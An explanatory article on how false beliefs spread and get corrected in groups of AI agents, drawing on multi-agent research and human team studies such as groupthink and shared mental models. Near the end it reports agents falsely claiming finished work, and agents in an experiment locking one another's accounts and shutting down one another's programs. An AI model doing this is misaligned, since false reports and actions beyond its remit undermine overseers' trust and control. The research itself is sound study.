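# How false beliefs spread and get corrected in organizations of AI agents

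## What it means for a group of AI agents to hold a false belief

An organization of AI agents is a group of programs that divide a task, pass results to one another and combine them into a single answer. Each program runs on a large language model, software that produces text by continuing the text it receives. Companies use such groups to research questions on the web, write and review software, and search code for security flaws. When one agent gets a fact wrong and passes it on, the others may build on it, and the whole group can end up acting on the mistake. Computer scientists study this under several names, including error propagation and error cascades, and they have not always measured the same thing.

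### Agents, contexts and handoffs

An agent is a language model that works toward a task in steps, using tools and exchanging messages. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, a 2025 engineering post, describes an agent as a model using tools in a loop. The model reads its instructions, calls a tool such as a web search, reads the result and chooses the next step.

At each step, a model can draw only on what it learned in training and on its context, which is the text it receives as input. The context includes the instructions, tool results, messages from other agents and the agent's own earlier output. Two copies of the same model can give different answers to the same question if their contexts differ.

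A handoff is the point at which one agent's output becomes another agent's input. Handoffs usually shorten the information being passed on. In an example from Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* (2026), a customer-support agent needs to know about an order. A separate lookup agent reads more than 2,000 tokens (word fragments) of order history and passes on a summary of 50 to 100 tokens. The support agent can then concentrate on the customer's problem, but it cannot check the summary against the history. The post compares a series of such handoffs to the game of telephone.

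Some groups also have a shared memory, such as a file, task list or forum that several agents read and write to. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 45 agents looked for vulnerabilities in 15 open-source projects and coordinated through a common forum. A wrong entry in shared memory can enter the context of any agent that reads it, even long after the agent that wrote it has finished.

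### Chain, star and mesh

In a chain, each agent works on the output of the agent before it. In a star, a central agent called the orchestrator assigns work to the others and combines their results. *InconLens* (2026), a paper on diagnosing such systems, adds that the orchestrator monitors progress and decides whether to continue, revise the strategy or stop. In a mesh, agents message one another directly. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, offers both a star and a mesh. According to Anthropic's documentation, its "subagents" report only to the main agent, while members of an "agent team", an experimental feature, message each other and share a task list. Team members do not receive the conversation the lead agent had before starting them.

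Real software does not always fit one label. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) classes the popular framework AutoGen as a mesh, while *ST-EVO* (2026), a paper on how agents should connect, lists it as a star. The right label depends largely on how a developer sets the software up.

Anthropic's Research feature, described in the 2025 post, is organized as a star, with a lead agent at the center. The lead receives the user's question, plans the research, and saves the plan to memory, because the system truncates any context that grows past 200,000 tokens. It then starts several subagents, typically three to five at once, each with its own context and part of the question. They search the web and return summaries of their findings. The lead combines these, starts more subagents if it needs them, and passes the result to a final agent, which goes through the documents and the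 draft to place citations. The subagents work separately, so if two of them find conflicting figures, the lead can spot the conflict only if both figures appear in their summaries.

People build groups like this because they can outperform a single agent. On an internal research test, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4 leading several Claude Sonnet 4 subagents beat Opus 4 working alone by 90.2%. Those models are old now, and the advantage is far from universal. The company's 2026 post describes teams that spent months on elaborate multi-agent designs, then got equivalent results by writing better prompts for one agent.

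### A wrong number in a supplier report

In an invented example, four agents work in a chain to prepare a report on whether a manufacturer should renew a contract with a supplier. The contract allows up to 15% of parts to be defective. The supplier's true defect rate is 21%, but the researcher agent swaps the digits when copying from the inspection log and records 12%.

| Agent | What its context holds | What it writes |
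|---|---|---|
| Researcher | The inspection log: 84 of 400 sampled parts defective, or 21% | "Defect rate: 12%" |
| Analyst | The researcher's notes and the 15% limit | The supplier is 3 points under the limit; an order of 50,000 parts will include about 6,000 defective ones |
| Writer | The analyst's findings | A draft that repeats these figures and recommends renewal |
| Reviewer | The writer's draft | "The recommendation follows from the figures. Approved." |

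No agent after the first handoff has anything in its context that contradicts the 12%. The figure is plausible for a supplier with a 15% limit, and the analyst correctly calculates that 12% of 50,000 is 6,000. The reviewer can confirm that the numbers agree, but they agree because they all come from the same wrong one. The true rate would mean 10,500 defective parts and a breach of contract. Only the log could expose the mistake, and it stayed with the researcher. The draft also lacks provenance, a record of where the figure came from and which agents it passed through.

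Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, built a chain with these same four roles to analyze company filings. Their analyst worked only from the researcher's output, and their reviewer checked internal consistency without access to the source documents. They illustrate the danger with a false cost figure for Boeing of $71.2 billion (the true figure was $63.1 billion). The analyst turns it into a percentage increase, the writer attributes the increase to supply-chain trouble, and the reviewer praises the reasoning.

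### What counts as believing

Philosophers still disagree about whether language models believe anything. Researchers can study errors in groups of agents without settling that question, as long as they use "belief" to mean something an observer can check.

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) treats a belief as a hidden quantity that is justified by how well it predicts a model's outputs. Smolin and Wilder questioned a range of models about 500 cases from each of three areas (screening for kidney disease, the party game Werewolf, and the results of social science experiments). They asked about each case in 16 ways, with some prompts requesting a probability and others a decision or a bet. From a model's answers to some of the prompts, they inferred its degree of belief about each case as a single number, then used that number to predict the remaining answers.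 The predictions ranked the answers correctly about 80 to 95% of the time for highly capable models, but did much worse for weaker ones. The test covered only yes-or-no questions, but for those questions "belief" describes a real regularity in the behavior of strong models.

They also found that the inferred belief shifts while a model reasons, so a running copy can hold a belief that a fresh copy of the same model would not. In a group, it therefore makes sense to attribute a belief to an agent together with its context. The analyst "believes" the 12% because of what is in its context, and a second copy of the same model would probably write 21% if it had the log in its context.

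To track a claim through a group, researchers need a cruder test that they can apply to transcripts. An agent adopts a claim when its output states the claim or would fail without it. This follows the definition in Xie and colleagues' model, which treats false claims as a kind of contagion. The reviewer in the supplier case never writes "12%", but it meets the second condition because its approval would not hold up if the figure were 21%. Searching the transcript for the number would miss this.

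An agent can mention a claim without believing it. If the analyst wrote "the notes give 12%, but the inspection log gives 21%", it would be rejecting the false figure. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (Rodrigues, 2026) shows how much counting mentions as beliefs can distort a result. Three agents planned a trip, and the booking agent's instructions named the wrong city. A language model judged what share of the facts each output contradicted, and the average rose from 0.289 to 0.554 when every agent received its teammates' full output. The judge had counted agents' reports of a teammate's error as errors, which made it look as if the wrong city had spread.

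But the judge had flagged every statement that conflicted with the facts, including ones like "the booking record lists Lisbon, but the task says Barcelona". Rodrigues had three other models re-label the outputs and count only values that an agent asserted as its own. The increase disappeared (−0.02, statistically indistinguishable from zero). Of 50 outputs from the booking agent's teammates, 49 attributed the wrong city to someone else.

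That is good evidence about measurement but weaker evidence about how well agents resist errors. No human has yet checked the labels, and the prompts told agents to point out discrepancies. The teammates also had the right destination to compare against, whereas the supplier team has no correct information to check its belief against.

### False claims and unsupported claims

An agent's claim can be factually wrong, or it can be unsupported by the evidence the agent had. Most research on language models distinguishes these two errors. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), for instance, divides hallucinations (fluent but wrong output) into failures of factuality and failures of faithfulness. Xie and colleagues apply the distinction to groups of agents. Under their definitions, a factual error contradicts the task's reference for what is true, while an unsupported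 claim contradicts the agent's evidence or has no support in it. That evidence includes messages from other agents.

Because of those messages, agents soon make claims that have one kind of error without the other. The researcher's 12% is both false and unsupported, since the log in its context showed 21%. The analyst's "3 points under the limit" is also false, but the analyst's evidence fully supports it. A researcher that guessed 21% without opening the log would have made a true claim with no support, and a team that accepts such guesses will soon accept a false one.

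Which standard to apply depends on what one wants to know. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) wanted to find the agent that introduced each error in three "deep research" systems, which search the web and write long reports with citations. So they tested each agent against its own inputs and took those inputs to be correct. Even excluding inherited errors, most agents made many mistakes of support or citation. In AI-Q, a system from the chip company Nvidia, 70.8% of the sampled sentences from the researcher agent contained such a mistake, compared with 3.8% of the snippets another agent copied from web pages.

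Applied to the supplier team, the same test would find fault with one agent and not the other three, even though the report's conclusion is false. It locates the source of the error well but gives little information about the damage. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) score factual errors and faithfulness to sources separately, at the input and output of each agent. They argue that the final answer hides too much, since a group may answer correctly because every agent rejected a false claim, or because one agent adopted it and another repaired the harm.

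### When the group holds the claim

A group is in false consensus when most of its agents have adopted the same false claim and keep it over several rounds. The formal version comes again from Xie and colleagues. For one run of the system, let Xᵢ(t) equal 1 if agent *i* has adopted the claim at round *t*, and 0 otherwise. With *n* agents, the share that has adopted it is

S(t) = (X₁(t) + X₂(t) + … + Xₙ(t)) / n

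and false consensus means that S(t) stays above a chosen threshold τ for a chosen number of consecutive rounds. (Xie and colleagues average over many runs, so their S(t) is an expected share.) "Most" sets τ at one half. The requirement of several rounds excludes a claim that flares up in a discussion and dies when someone objects. Both settings are conventions, and a study with a lower threshold will report more false consensus from the same transcripts.

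In the supplier case, the share rises from 1/4 to 2/4, 3/4 and 4/4 as the work moves down the chain. The agents have no chance to change their minds in a single pass, so it is too early to call this a consensus. If the four agents instead update the report every month, starting from the previous version, each update is another round. The definition of consensus applies if the 12% is still in the report after a few rounds.

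Philosophers would call this a summative account of group belief, because it adds up what the members believe. Gilbert (1987), in *Modelling collective belief*, argued that everyday talk of what a group believes better fits a model in which the members jointly accept a view as the group's own. The summative account is practical for agents because anyone with the transcripts can count how many hold a belief. But that count doesn't show whether the group's final output is correct. If the orchestrator in a star with five workers puts a wrong figure into the final report, only one of the six agents has adopted the false belief, so there is no false consensus, but the user still gets a false report.

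### Divergence, deference and correction

Someone who designs a group of agents can influence the fate of a false claim in three main ways.

Divergence is how much the agents' beliefs differ. Some overlap is necessary, because agents that disagree about the assignment cannot combine their work. Human teams also coordinate through shared mental models, meaning a common understanding of the task and the roles. But if the agents' beliefs overlap too much, none of them is in a position to object. According to Anthropic's 2026 study of multi-agent systems, only context, model and scaffolding (the software around the model) distinguish one agent from another. In one of its experiments, 18 of 30 agents that started at the same time on the same model gave a branch of their code the same name. Adding a second reviewer to the supplier team would achieve little if it read the same draft. Giving the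 existing reviewer the inspection log would make its context differ in a relevant way.

Deference means giving another agent's judgment more weight than one's own, with or without good reason. How much agents defer, and to whom, is a separate choice from which agents are connected. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) makes this explicit by specifying, for each class of decision, either one agent with authority or a rule such as a vote or a weighted average. Two groups with identical connections can therefore settle the same disagreement in opposite ways. No level of deference is safe in every case, because an agent that defers too readily will accept an unreliable source, and one that defers too little will ignore the one colleague who has the decisive fact.

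Correction covers who checks claims, at which handoff, with what evidence, and what happens after a check fails. If someone compares the researcher's notes with the log and changes 12% to 21%, the analyst's figure of 6,000 defective parts, the writer's recommendation and the reviewer's approval all stay the same. Repairing the report requires a rollback, which withdraws both the false claim and the work built on it. A rollback is possible only if somebody knows which work relied on the claim.

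## What research on human teams says about shared beliefs

Since about 1990, psychologists have studied how much team members should believe in common, and most of their work suggests that teams do better when members understand the job in the same way. An older theory, groupthink, blames several famous disasters on groups whose members agreed too readily. Both can be right because they mostly concern different beliefs. The teamwork research measured what members knew about their task and one another, while groupthink is about how a group settles on a decision.

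### Shared mental models

A mental model is a person's organized knowledge of how something works, which they use to explain what is happening and predict what comes next. Cannon-Bowers and Salas extended the idea to teams in 1990, after noticing that expert teams could often coordinate without talking. They proposed that the members of such teams hold similar mental models, so each can anticipate what the others will do. For example, a nurse who understands an operation the same way the surgeon does can have the next instrument ready before the surgeon asks.

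In 1993 Cannon-Bowers, Salas and Converse divided this common knowledge into four models:

- Equipment: how the team's tools and technology work
- Task: procedures, strategies and the conditions the team may face
- Team interaction: who is responsible for what, and how members work together
- Team: what each member knows, and what each is good and bad at

Later researchers usually combine equipment and task as "taskwork", and call the rest "teamwork".

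*The influence of shared mental models on team process and performance* (Mathieu, Heffner and colleagues, 2000) describes an early test in which 56 pairs of undergraduates flew missions in a combat flight simulation. Each student rated how closely various concepts were related, and a network algorithm measured how alike the two students' ratings were. Pairs whose ratings were more alike worked together better and performed better, but similarity was related to performance only through how well the pairs worked together. Agreement seems to have helped these pairs act together, which is different from helping them reach correct conclusions.

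*The Cognitive Underpinnings of Effective Teamwork* (DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus, 2010) pooled 65 studies covering 3,738 groups. Team cognition, which includes shared mental models and knowledge of who knows what, had an average correlation of 0.38 with team performance after correction for measurement error. Cohesion and teamwork behavior together explained 11.6% of the variation in performance, and adding team cognition raised this to 18.4%. The correlation was weaker for objective measures, such as a score in a simulation (0.31), than for people's ratings of a team (0.44), perhaps because raters give credit to teams that look coordinated. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus also expect that working together both builds common understanding and depends on it.

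The choice of measure affects the results too. *Measuring Shared Team Mental Models* (DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus, 2010) reviewed 23 studies and found that shared mental models predicted good teamwork only when researchers had mapped how members organize their knowledge. Simple rating scales did not capture enough to predict teamwork, although every kind of measure predicted performance.

Some field studies are less encouraging. Smith-Jentsch, Mathieu and Kraiger (2005), in *Investigating linear and interactive effects of shared mental models*, compared data from 306 air traffic controllers with the safety and efficiency records of 47 airports. They found no straightforward relation between shared models and either outcome, though two kinds of shared model in combination predicted both. *Assessing the similarity of mental models of operating room team members* found that surgical teams largely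 agreed on when to do each task but agreed poorly on who was responsible for half the tasks in each procedure. According to the paper, nobody knows how much agreement is best.

### Similar models can be wrong

Cannon-Bowers and Salas later defined shared mental models as knowledge that lets members "form accurate explanations and expectations for the task". But Mathieu and colleagues warned that "similarity does not equal quality", because teammates can see a situation in the same way and all be mistaken. The four agents in the supplier example likewise share one consistent picture of a supplier that does not exist.

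Lim and Klein (2006), in *Team mental models and team performance*, measured similarity and accuracy separately in 71 combat teams of the Singapore Army. Ten weeks after the teams formed, each soldier rated how closely related each pair of 14 statements about equipment, procedures and tasks was, and did the same for 14 statements about how team members interact. Software turned each set of ratings into a network of linked statements. Similarity was the average share of links that two teammates' networks had in common, and accuracy was the average overlap between the teammates' networks and the network of three experienced captains. Three weeks later, assessors scored the teams on six jungle exercises, such as laying an ambush.

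For taskwork, team performance had a correlation of 0.29 with similarity and 0.42 with accuracy. For teamwork, the correlations were 0.21 and 0.23. Accuracy had the higher correlation in both cases, but it was hard to separate from similarity. Teams with similar taskwork models tended to have accurate ones (a correlation of 0.57), partly because soldiers who all match the experts must also match one another. When Lim and Klein analyzed both together and allowed for differences between battalions, each contributed separately, with similarity contributing more than accuracy (standardized coefficients of 0.32 and 0.19).

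They had also expected agreement to help less when the model was wrong. They found no sign of this, though 71 teams may be too few to detect it. But a 2005 laboratory study by Mathieu and others found that teams performed best when they shared a high-quality model of teamwork. Accuracy and agreement both seem to be associated with success, but there is little evidence on how much harm a shared mistake does.

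None of the Singapore teams came close to full agreement, and teammates had only a fifth of their links in common on average. Some teams may also converge because their members are easygoing, whether or not they are right. In *Team Composition, Cognition, and Effectiveness* (2010), a study of 67 three-person teams doing a simulated search task, teams with higher average cognitive ability had mental models that were both more accurate and more similar. Teams with more agreeable members also had more similar models.

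### Transactive memory

Members of a team can also divide up knowledge instead of duplicating it. One member can leave a subject to a colleague and remember only who knows it. The psychologist Daniel Wegner developed this idea in the mid-1980s and called it transactive memory.

Meske, Hermanns and Brachten (2026), in *The GenAI Who Knew Too Little*, break the process into three steps. Members learn who knows what (encoding), keep track of it (storage), and go to the right person when they need something (retrieval). In 2003 Kyle Lewis published a questionnaire that is now a common way to measure how well teams do this. Members answer questions about specialization (whether they know different things), credibility (whether they trust one another's knowledge) and coordination (whether they combine it smoothly).

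Credibility is a form of deference, which is risky when only one member holds the facts on a subject. Nobody else can notice when that member gets one wrong, as with the researcher's 12% in the supplier example.

In the 2010 meta-analysis, transactive memory was more strongly linked with performance than shared mental models were (0.44 against 0.32). *The cognitive underpinnings of effective teamwork* (Mesmer-Magnus, Niler and colleagues, 2017) repeated the analysis with 128 studies and found the reverse (0.29 for transactive memory against 0.39 for shared mental models). Transactive memory was still more strongly linked with how well teams worked together (0.44 against 0.32).

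Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues suggest that today's more specialized and dispersed teams depend more on common understanding. Alternatively, the ranking may never have been stable. Only four of the 65 studies in the 2010 analysis measured both kinds of knowledge, so the analysis mostly compared different teams doing different work. The figures for shared models also combine studies of how similar members' models were with studies of how accurate they were, so they do not show how much agreement alone helps.

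A team can combine the two arrangements. Even members who know entirely different facts need roughly the same understanding of who knows what.

### Groupthink

The writer William H. Whyte coined the word "groupthink" in 1952, and the psychologist Irving Janis turned it into a theory in the early 1970s. Janis argued that members of a close-knit group can want agreement so much that they stop appraising alternatives realistically. His main case was the failed American invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs in 1961. President Kennedy's advisers accepted the CIA's plan without questioning its assumptions, such as that Cuba's air force was weak. One adviser, Arthur Schlesinger, objected at first and then played down his doubts.

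Janis thought that cohesion was necessary for groupthink but became dangerous only when combined with faults in the group's organization or a stressful situation. The faults included isolation from outside opinion, a leader who pushed a preferred option, members with similar backgrounds, and no set procedure for weighing options. The stress could come from an outside threat, a recent failure or a moral dilemma.

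Irving Janis listed eight symptoms of groupthink. Members think the group is invulnerable and do not question its morality. They explain away warnings and stereotype opponents. They censor their own doubts, believe that everyone agrees, and put pressure on anyone who dissents. Some become "mindguards", who shield the group from unwelcome information. Self-censorship and the belief that everyone agrees reinforce each other. A member with doubts hears no objections, concludes that the others are convinced, and stays silent, which gives the next doubter the same impression.

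Most of Janis's remedies are meant to keep members from learning the group's preferred answer too early, or to bring in people who do not share it. He advised leaders to withhold their opinions when assigning a task and to stay away from many of the meetings. He also recommended having several independent groups work on the same problem. Members were to criticize the group's ideas, discuss them with trusted outsiders and question invited experts. A different member was to play devil's advocate at each meeting, although an appointed critic may be less persuasive than someone who really disagrees. Kennedy used several of these methods during the Cuban Missile Crisis in 1962, which Janis presented as a success by nearly the same group that had approved the Bay of Pigs invasion.

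Groupthink theory became far more popular than its evidence justified. In 1990, Park found only 16 empirical studies of it, which gave partial support. None showed that cohesion by itself had a significant effect on groupthink. In a 1985 experiment, Leana found no effect from the combination of cohesion and leadership style either. Fodor and Smith found that power-seeking leaders made groups more prone to groupthink, but Callaway, Marriott and Esser found that groups with dominant members made better decisions and voiced more disagreement. Cohesion is also usually good for teams. A meta-analysis that DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus drew on found an average correlation of about 0.32 between cohesion and performance.

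Even the original groupthink cases are in doubt. In 1998, Kramer reexamined the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam decisions using evidence Janis did not have. He concluded that Kennedy and Johnson had consulted more outsiders than Janis believed and relied more on their own interpretation of events than on consensus among their advisers.

Aldag and Fuller argued in 1993 that Janis had generalized from a small and selective sample, and that his terms assumed failure from the start. Their alternative, the general group problem-solving model, describes the same process in neutral terms, such as "number of alternatives" instead of "too few alternatives". It also adds influences that Janis neglected, such as office politics, the leader's power, the rule for making the decision and how long the group has existed. In this model, cohesion can help or harm, since members who have worked together for years may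 feel freer to challenge one another. Baron proposed a different model in 2005. He argued that groupthink's symptoms are common even without the conditions Janis thought necessary, and traced them to identification with the group, strong norms and members' low confidence in their own ability.

Defenders of Janis reasonably reply that laboratory groups of strangers with nothing at stake lack the loyalty and pressure his theory is about. Janis also never claimed that cohesion alone was enough to cause groupthink, so finding no separate effect of cohesion does not refute him, though Leana's experiment did test cohesion in combination with another condition. In a more quantitative study of the 1986 Challenger launch decision, Esser and Lindoerfer found clear signs of the conditions Janis described. But if laboratory tests cannot count against the theory, its defenders have to rely on case studies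 of known disasters, which cannot show how often similar groups decide well.

Parts of groupthink theory have more support than the theory as a whole. Research generally supports the idea that similar backgrounds among members and isolation from outside views contribute to groupthink. In 1989, McCauley found that these two conditions, along with a leader who promotes one option, predicted groupthink, while cohesion and other features of the situation did not.

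### Which beliefs to share

These findings suggest that team members should all know the team's goals, who is responsible for what, and who knows what. They should form their answers to the question separately before comparing them. In the supplier team, every agent would know that they are deciding on a renewal, that the contract allows 15% defective parts, and that the researcher has the inspection log. The reviewer would calculate the defect rate from the log before reading anyone else's figure.

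Research fairly consistently supports sharing goals and roles. In the 2017 meta-analysis, common knowledge about the team correlated with performance at 0.36, and common knowledge about the task at 0.30. In *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams*, Lindley, Burlin and colleagues (2026) give a similar list of what people working with AI agents should share: who knows and can do what; the goals, plans and responsibilities; and the reasons and assumptions behind the work. They add that participants can hold different views, and even disagree, as long as they understand their differences well enough to coordinate. They based this framework on earlier research and three case studies, and have not yet tested it.

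This evidence gives weaker support for having team members form their answers separately. That support comes from Janis's remedies, which he based largely on his case studies, and from the finding that isolated groups of similar people are more prone to groupthink. None of the main studies of shared models compared teams whose members formed answers separately with teams that formed them together. Experiments on hidden profiles, in which the facts everyone has point to the wrong option, address the question more directly.

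A team's common ground can also be hard to tell apart from the answer it is trying to reach. Before the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, American officers there believed that torpedoes dropped from aircraft could not sink ships in such shallow water. In Cannon-Bowers and colleagues' terms, this belief belonged to the task model because it concerned the conditions the team worked under. But it was false, and the officers' safety depended on it. If the contract in the supplier example allowed only 10% defects, telling every agent that the limit is 15% would coordinate them around a mistake. A team therefore needs a way to question its shared beliefs, especially factual assumptions that its members never had to work out for themselves.

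### How AI agents differ from human teams

Even people with similar backgrounds bring different education and experience to a team. AI agents are often copies of one model, so "who knows what" depends largely on which agent has read what. Calling one copy a "finance expert" may change how it writes, but does not give it facts that the other copies lack. A useful directory for such a group would record which agent has the inspection log, the contract or the customer's emails.

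Software can also copy text exactly and give it to every agent at once, whereas people need training and conversation to build a common understanding. Errors can therefore be shared as easily as goals and roles. Agents may still interpret the same text differently. Lindley and colleagues argue that having access to the same information differs from having a shared basis for action. They cite a 2024 study by Shaikh and colleagues in which language models did less than people to establish that they and their partners understood each other, and appeared to assume common ground.

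A person might suppress a doubt for fear of a manager or of exclusion. Agents have no careers to protect and no friends on the team to offend, so those fears cannot explain why an agent would do the same. Agents can still suppress doubts because language models learn from human writing, in which people often defer to a boss or a majority, and developers train them to give responses that people like. If agents give in to a unanimous group, as many people did in Solomon Asch's experiments on judging the length of lines, the explanation has to come from their training and context.

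Agents also usually remember little from one run to the next, which makes transactive memory harder to build. In the 2010 meta-analysis, its correlation with good teamwork was 0.85 in field studies and 0.60 in the laboratory, which DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus took as a sign that its value grows with repeated interaction. Meske and colleagues interviewed 14 knowledge workers who regularly used generative AI and concluded that the AI recognized a person's expertise only temporarily and had no lasting record of who knows what. Because the study was about people using AI tools, its finding may not apply to groups of agents with a shared memory. Without such a memory, though, agents start each new run with no record of who knows what or which sources proved reliable.

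The conditions for groupthink carry over unevenly:

| Condition in Janis's theory | Evidence from human groups | Closest equivalent among AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Cohesion | No separate effect in Park's review | None, if it means friendship or loyalty |
| Stress and recent failure | Did not predict groupthink in McCauley's study | Mostly absent; a new run does not remember past failures |
| Similar backgrounds | Generally supportive | Copies of one model |
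| Isolation from outside views | Generally supportive | Agents that read only one another's output |
| A leader who promotes one option | Mixed | An orchestrator whose instructions contain a conclusion |

The conditions with the best support in human groups are also the ones that AI agents can most easily reproduce, because they depend only on who the members are and what information reaches them, not on emotion or ambition. This table doesn't show that agents respond to those conditions as people do, but it gives researchers specific conditions to test.

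Some of Janis's remedies also cost much less to apply to agents. A company would rarely pay several committees to study the same contract, but a developer can start several separate runs and withhold each one's conclusion from the others. However, if every run uses the same model, this addresses the problem of isolated discussion but not that of similar backgrounds.

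## What agents must share to work together, and why they often do not share it

Agents can also differ too much in what they know and assume. Two agents that edit the same program on different assumptions may each write code that works alone but fails when combined. A group may choose the wrong option because one member has a decisive fact and never mentions it. Using copies of one model prevents neither problem, because the copies still have different contexts.

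### Two agents, one program

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether two agents can each add a feature to the same program. Its 652 tasks come from 12 popular open-source libraries. The two features in a task are always compatible, but in 77.3% of tasks the reference solutions make conflicting changes to the code. Each agent reads only the description of its own feature and works on a separate copy of the program. The agents can message each other at any time but cannot see each other's edits. At the end, software merges the two sets of changes and runs the tests for both features.

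Pairs of agents running on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half as often as one agent that built both features. The single agent could read both descriptions, so the gap measures what the pairs lost by having to communicate. In a small experiment with 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four.

The agents spent up to 20% of their steps on messages, yet they succeeded about as often when Khatua and colleagues removed the messaging tool. Messages did help agents avoid conflicting edits. When an agent sent a plan in its first turn, the two sets of changes conflicted 29.4% of the time, compared with 51.5% otherwise. But agents can agree on who edits which lines without agreeing on what the code should do. One pair divided the lines successfully but never discussed which parameter values their code would use, so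 the merged program failed.

Khatua and colleagues read 50 of the failed runs to find out why pairs failed. In 42%, one agent had clearly described its work and the description had reached the other agent's context, but the other agent carried on as if that work did not exist. In 32%, an agent did not do what it had promised. The remaining 26% were failures of communication, such as a question that nobody answered.

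Broken promises also spread false claims. One agent promised to add a check at lines 100 to 104 and later reported that it had finished, but the check was missing from the merged program. Its partner had relied on the report and could not inspect the first agent's copy of the code. Khatua and colleagues suspect that training contributes to the problem, because models learn to be wary of claims they cannot verify. That wariness is sensible when a user might be misleading them, but an agent in a separate workspace often has only its partner's word. They suggest pasting the relevant code into the message, so that the partner has something to check.

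### Failures between agents

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, studied a wider range of systems. They developed a list of failure types called MAST and applied its latest version to 1,642 transcripts. About 32% of the failures they recorded arose between agents, and the rest came from the design of the system or from poor checking. The failures between agents were of six types:

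| Failure | What happens | Share of all failures |
|---|---|---|
| Mismatch of reasoning and action | An agent does something other than what its reasoning supports | 13.2% |
| Derailment | The agents drift away from the task | 7.4% |
| No request for clarification | An agent proceeds although something is unclear or missing | 6.8% |
| Conversation reset | The discussion restarts and loses its progress | 2.2% |
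| Ignored input | An agent disregards what another has told it | 1.9% |
| Withheld information | An agent does not pass on something that others need | 0.85% |

In one case, an agent that operated a phone's functions knew what format a username had to take but did not tell its supervisor. The supervisor did not ask, and repeated attempts to log in failed.

Withholding looks rare in this table, but its frequency depends on how often a task gives one agent a fact that the others need. MAST describes failures in existing systems and does not control who knows what. An agent's omissions are also harder to notice than its self-contradictions.

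### One agent or many

Developers have disagreed about whether these problems are a reason to avoid groups of agents. In June 2025, Walden Yan of Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, argued in *Don't Build Multi-Agents* that they usually are. He imagined dividing the work of copying the game Flappy Bird between two subagents. One builds a background that looks like Super Mario Bros., and the other builds a bird that moves nothing like the original. Sending both subagents the full request would prevent some misunderstandings, but the bird and the background could still have different visual styles, because neither subagent can see what the other is choosing.

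Yan argued that "actions carry implicit decisions". Writing code involves many small choices about style and unusual cases, and an agent rarely states them. He recommended one agent that works through the task in order with the whole history in its context. If the history grew too long, a second model could compress it.

The next day, Anthropic published its account of the Research feature, in which a lead agent directs several subagents. Anthropic argued for using many agents largely because several agents with separate contexts can use more tokens than one. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, the number of tokens a system used explained 80% of the variation in performance. But Anthropic's multi-agent systems were expensive to run, using about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, compared with about four times as many for single agents.

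Anthropic had run into a version of Yan's problem. When the lead agent gave short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage", one subagent looked into the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. To solve this, Anthropic had the lead agent give each subagent an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear limits to its part of the task.

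The companies disagreed less than the titles of their posts suggest. Anthropic conceded that most coding has fewer tasks that can be done in parallel than research does, and that agents were not yet good at coordinating in real time. Yan noted that subagents were useful for answering well-defined questions. Both positions follow from the difference between reading and writing, since a subagent that edits a program may undermine other agents' work, while searching the web changes nothing they depend on.

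Cognition has since moved some way toward using groups of agents. In *Multi-Agents* (2026), Yan reported that the company now deploys systems in which several agents contribute but only one makes changes. In one example, a reviewing agent finds an average of two bugs in each set of changes that Devin submits, and about 58% of those bugs are severe. The review works best when the reviewer starts without the coding agent's context, because it then has to work out from the code what the program does and may question an instruction that the coding agent accepted. These results come from Cognition's own product, but they fit the conclusion from human teams that members should share the goal and reach their judgments separately.

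Devin can also manage other copies of itself on larger projects. Yan found that the managing agents assumed their subagents knew things they had never been told, and that subagents did not by default report discoveries that should have changed another agent's work. He still regarded loose networks of agents negotiating with one another as "mostly a distraction".

More recent models are better at writing code in parallel. In experiments that Anthropic published in August 2026, groups of up to 80 agents spent 12 hours building a fantasy game. Agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed hundreds of changes to the shared code but merged few of them. Agents running on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, largely by avoiding one another's files. Only Sonnet 5 agents worked on shared files and still merged most of their changes. All the games were bad, however,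 so a high merge rate doesn't prove that the agents shared a good plan.

A lack of shared context can also give agents false beliefs about one another. In another of the August experiments, Anthropic told three agents each to convert the same program into a different programming language, without telling them about one another. Every model it tested soon mistook the other agents' changes for deliberate interference, and the agents began to lock one another's accounts and shut down one another's programs. They usually stopped if they realized the others were following conflicting instructions. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled.

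### Hidden profiles

Agents that share a goal and have no conflicts can still fail because they do not pool what they know. Psychologists study this failure with hidden profiles, which are decision problems where the facts everyone has point to a wrong option and group members can find the right one only by combining their private facts. Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced the method in 1985.

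Li, Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, used it to test groups of AI agents. In one of their problems, four agents must decide where to evacuate a village:

| Destination | What all four know | What only one agent knows |
|---|---|---|
| West City | A bridge leads there, and the hotels have supplies | Agent 1: the river is just below the bridge. Agent 2: a dam upstream is about to release water |
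| East Town | A tunnel leads there, and the town offers shelter and volunteers | Agent 3: a supply truck was heading for the tunnel. Agent 4: a massive fire is blocking the truck |
| North Hill | A driveway and walking trails lead there, but a mudslide blocks the trails, and the school lacks privacy | Nothing |

The common facts make North Hill look like the worst choice. No single private fact changes that. For example, a high river may not matter unless more water is coming. Together, the first two private facts rule out the bridge, and the other two rule out the tunnel. The villagers can still drive to North Hill, so it is the right answer. Every statement in the problem is true, and the group can reach a false conclusion without any agent making a factual mistake.

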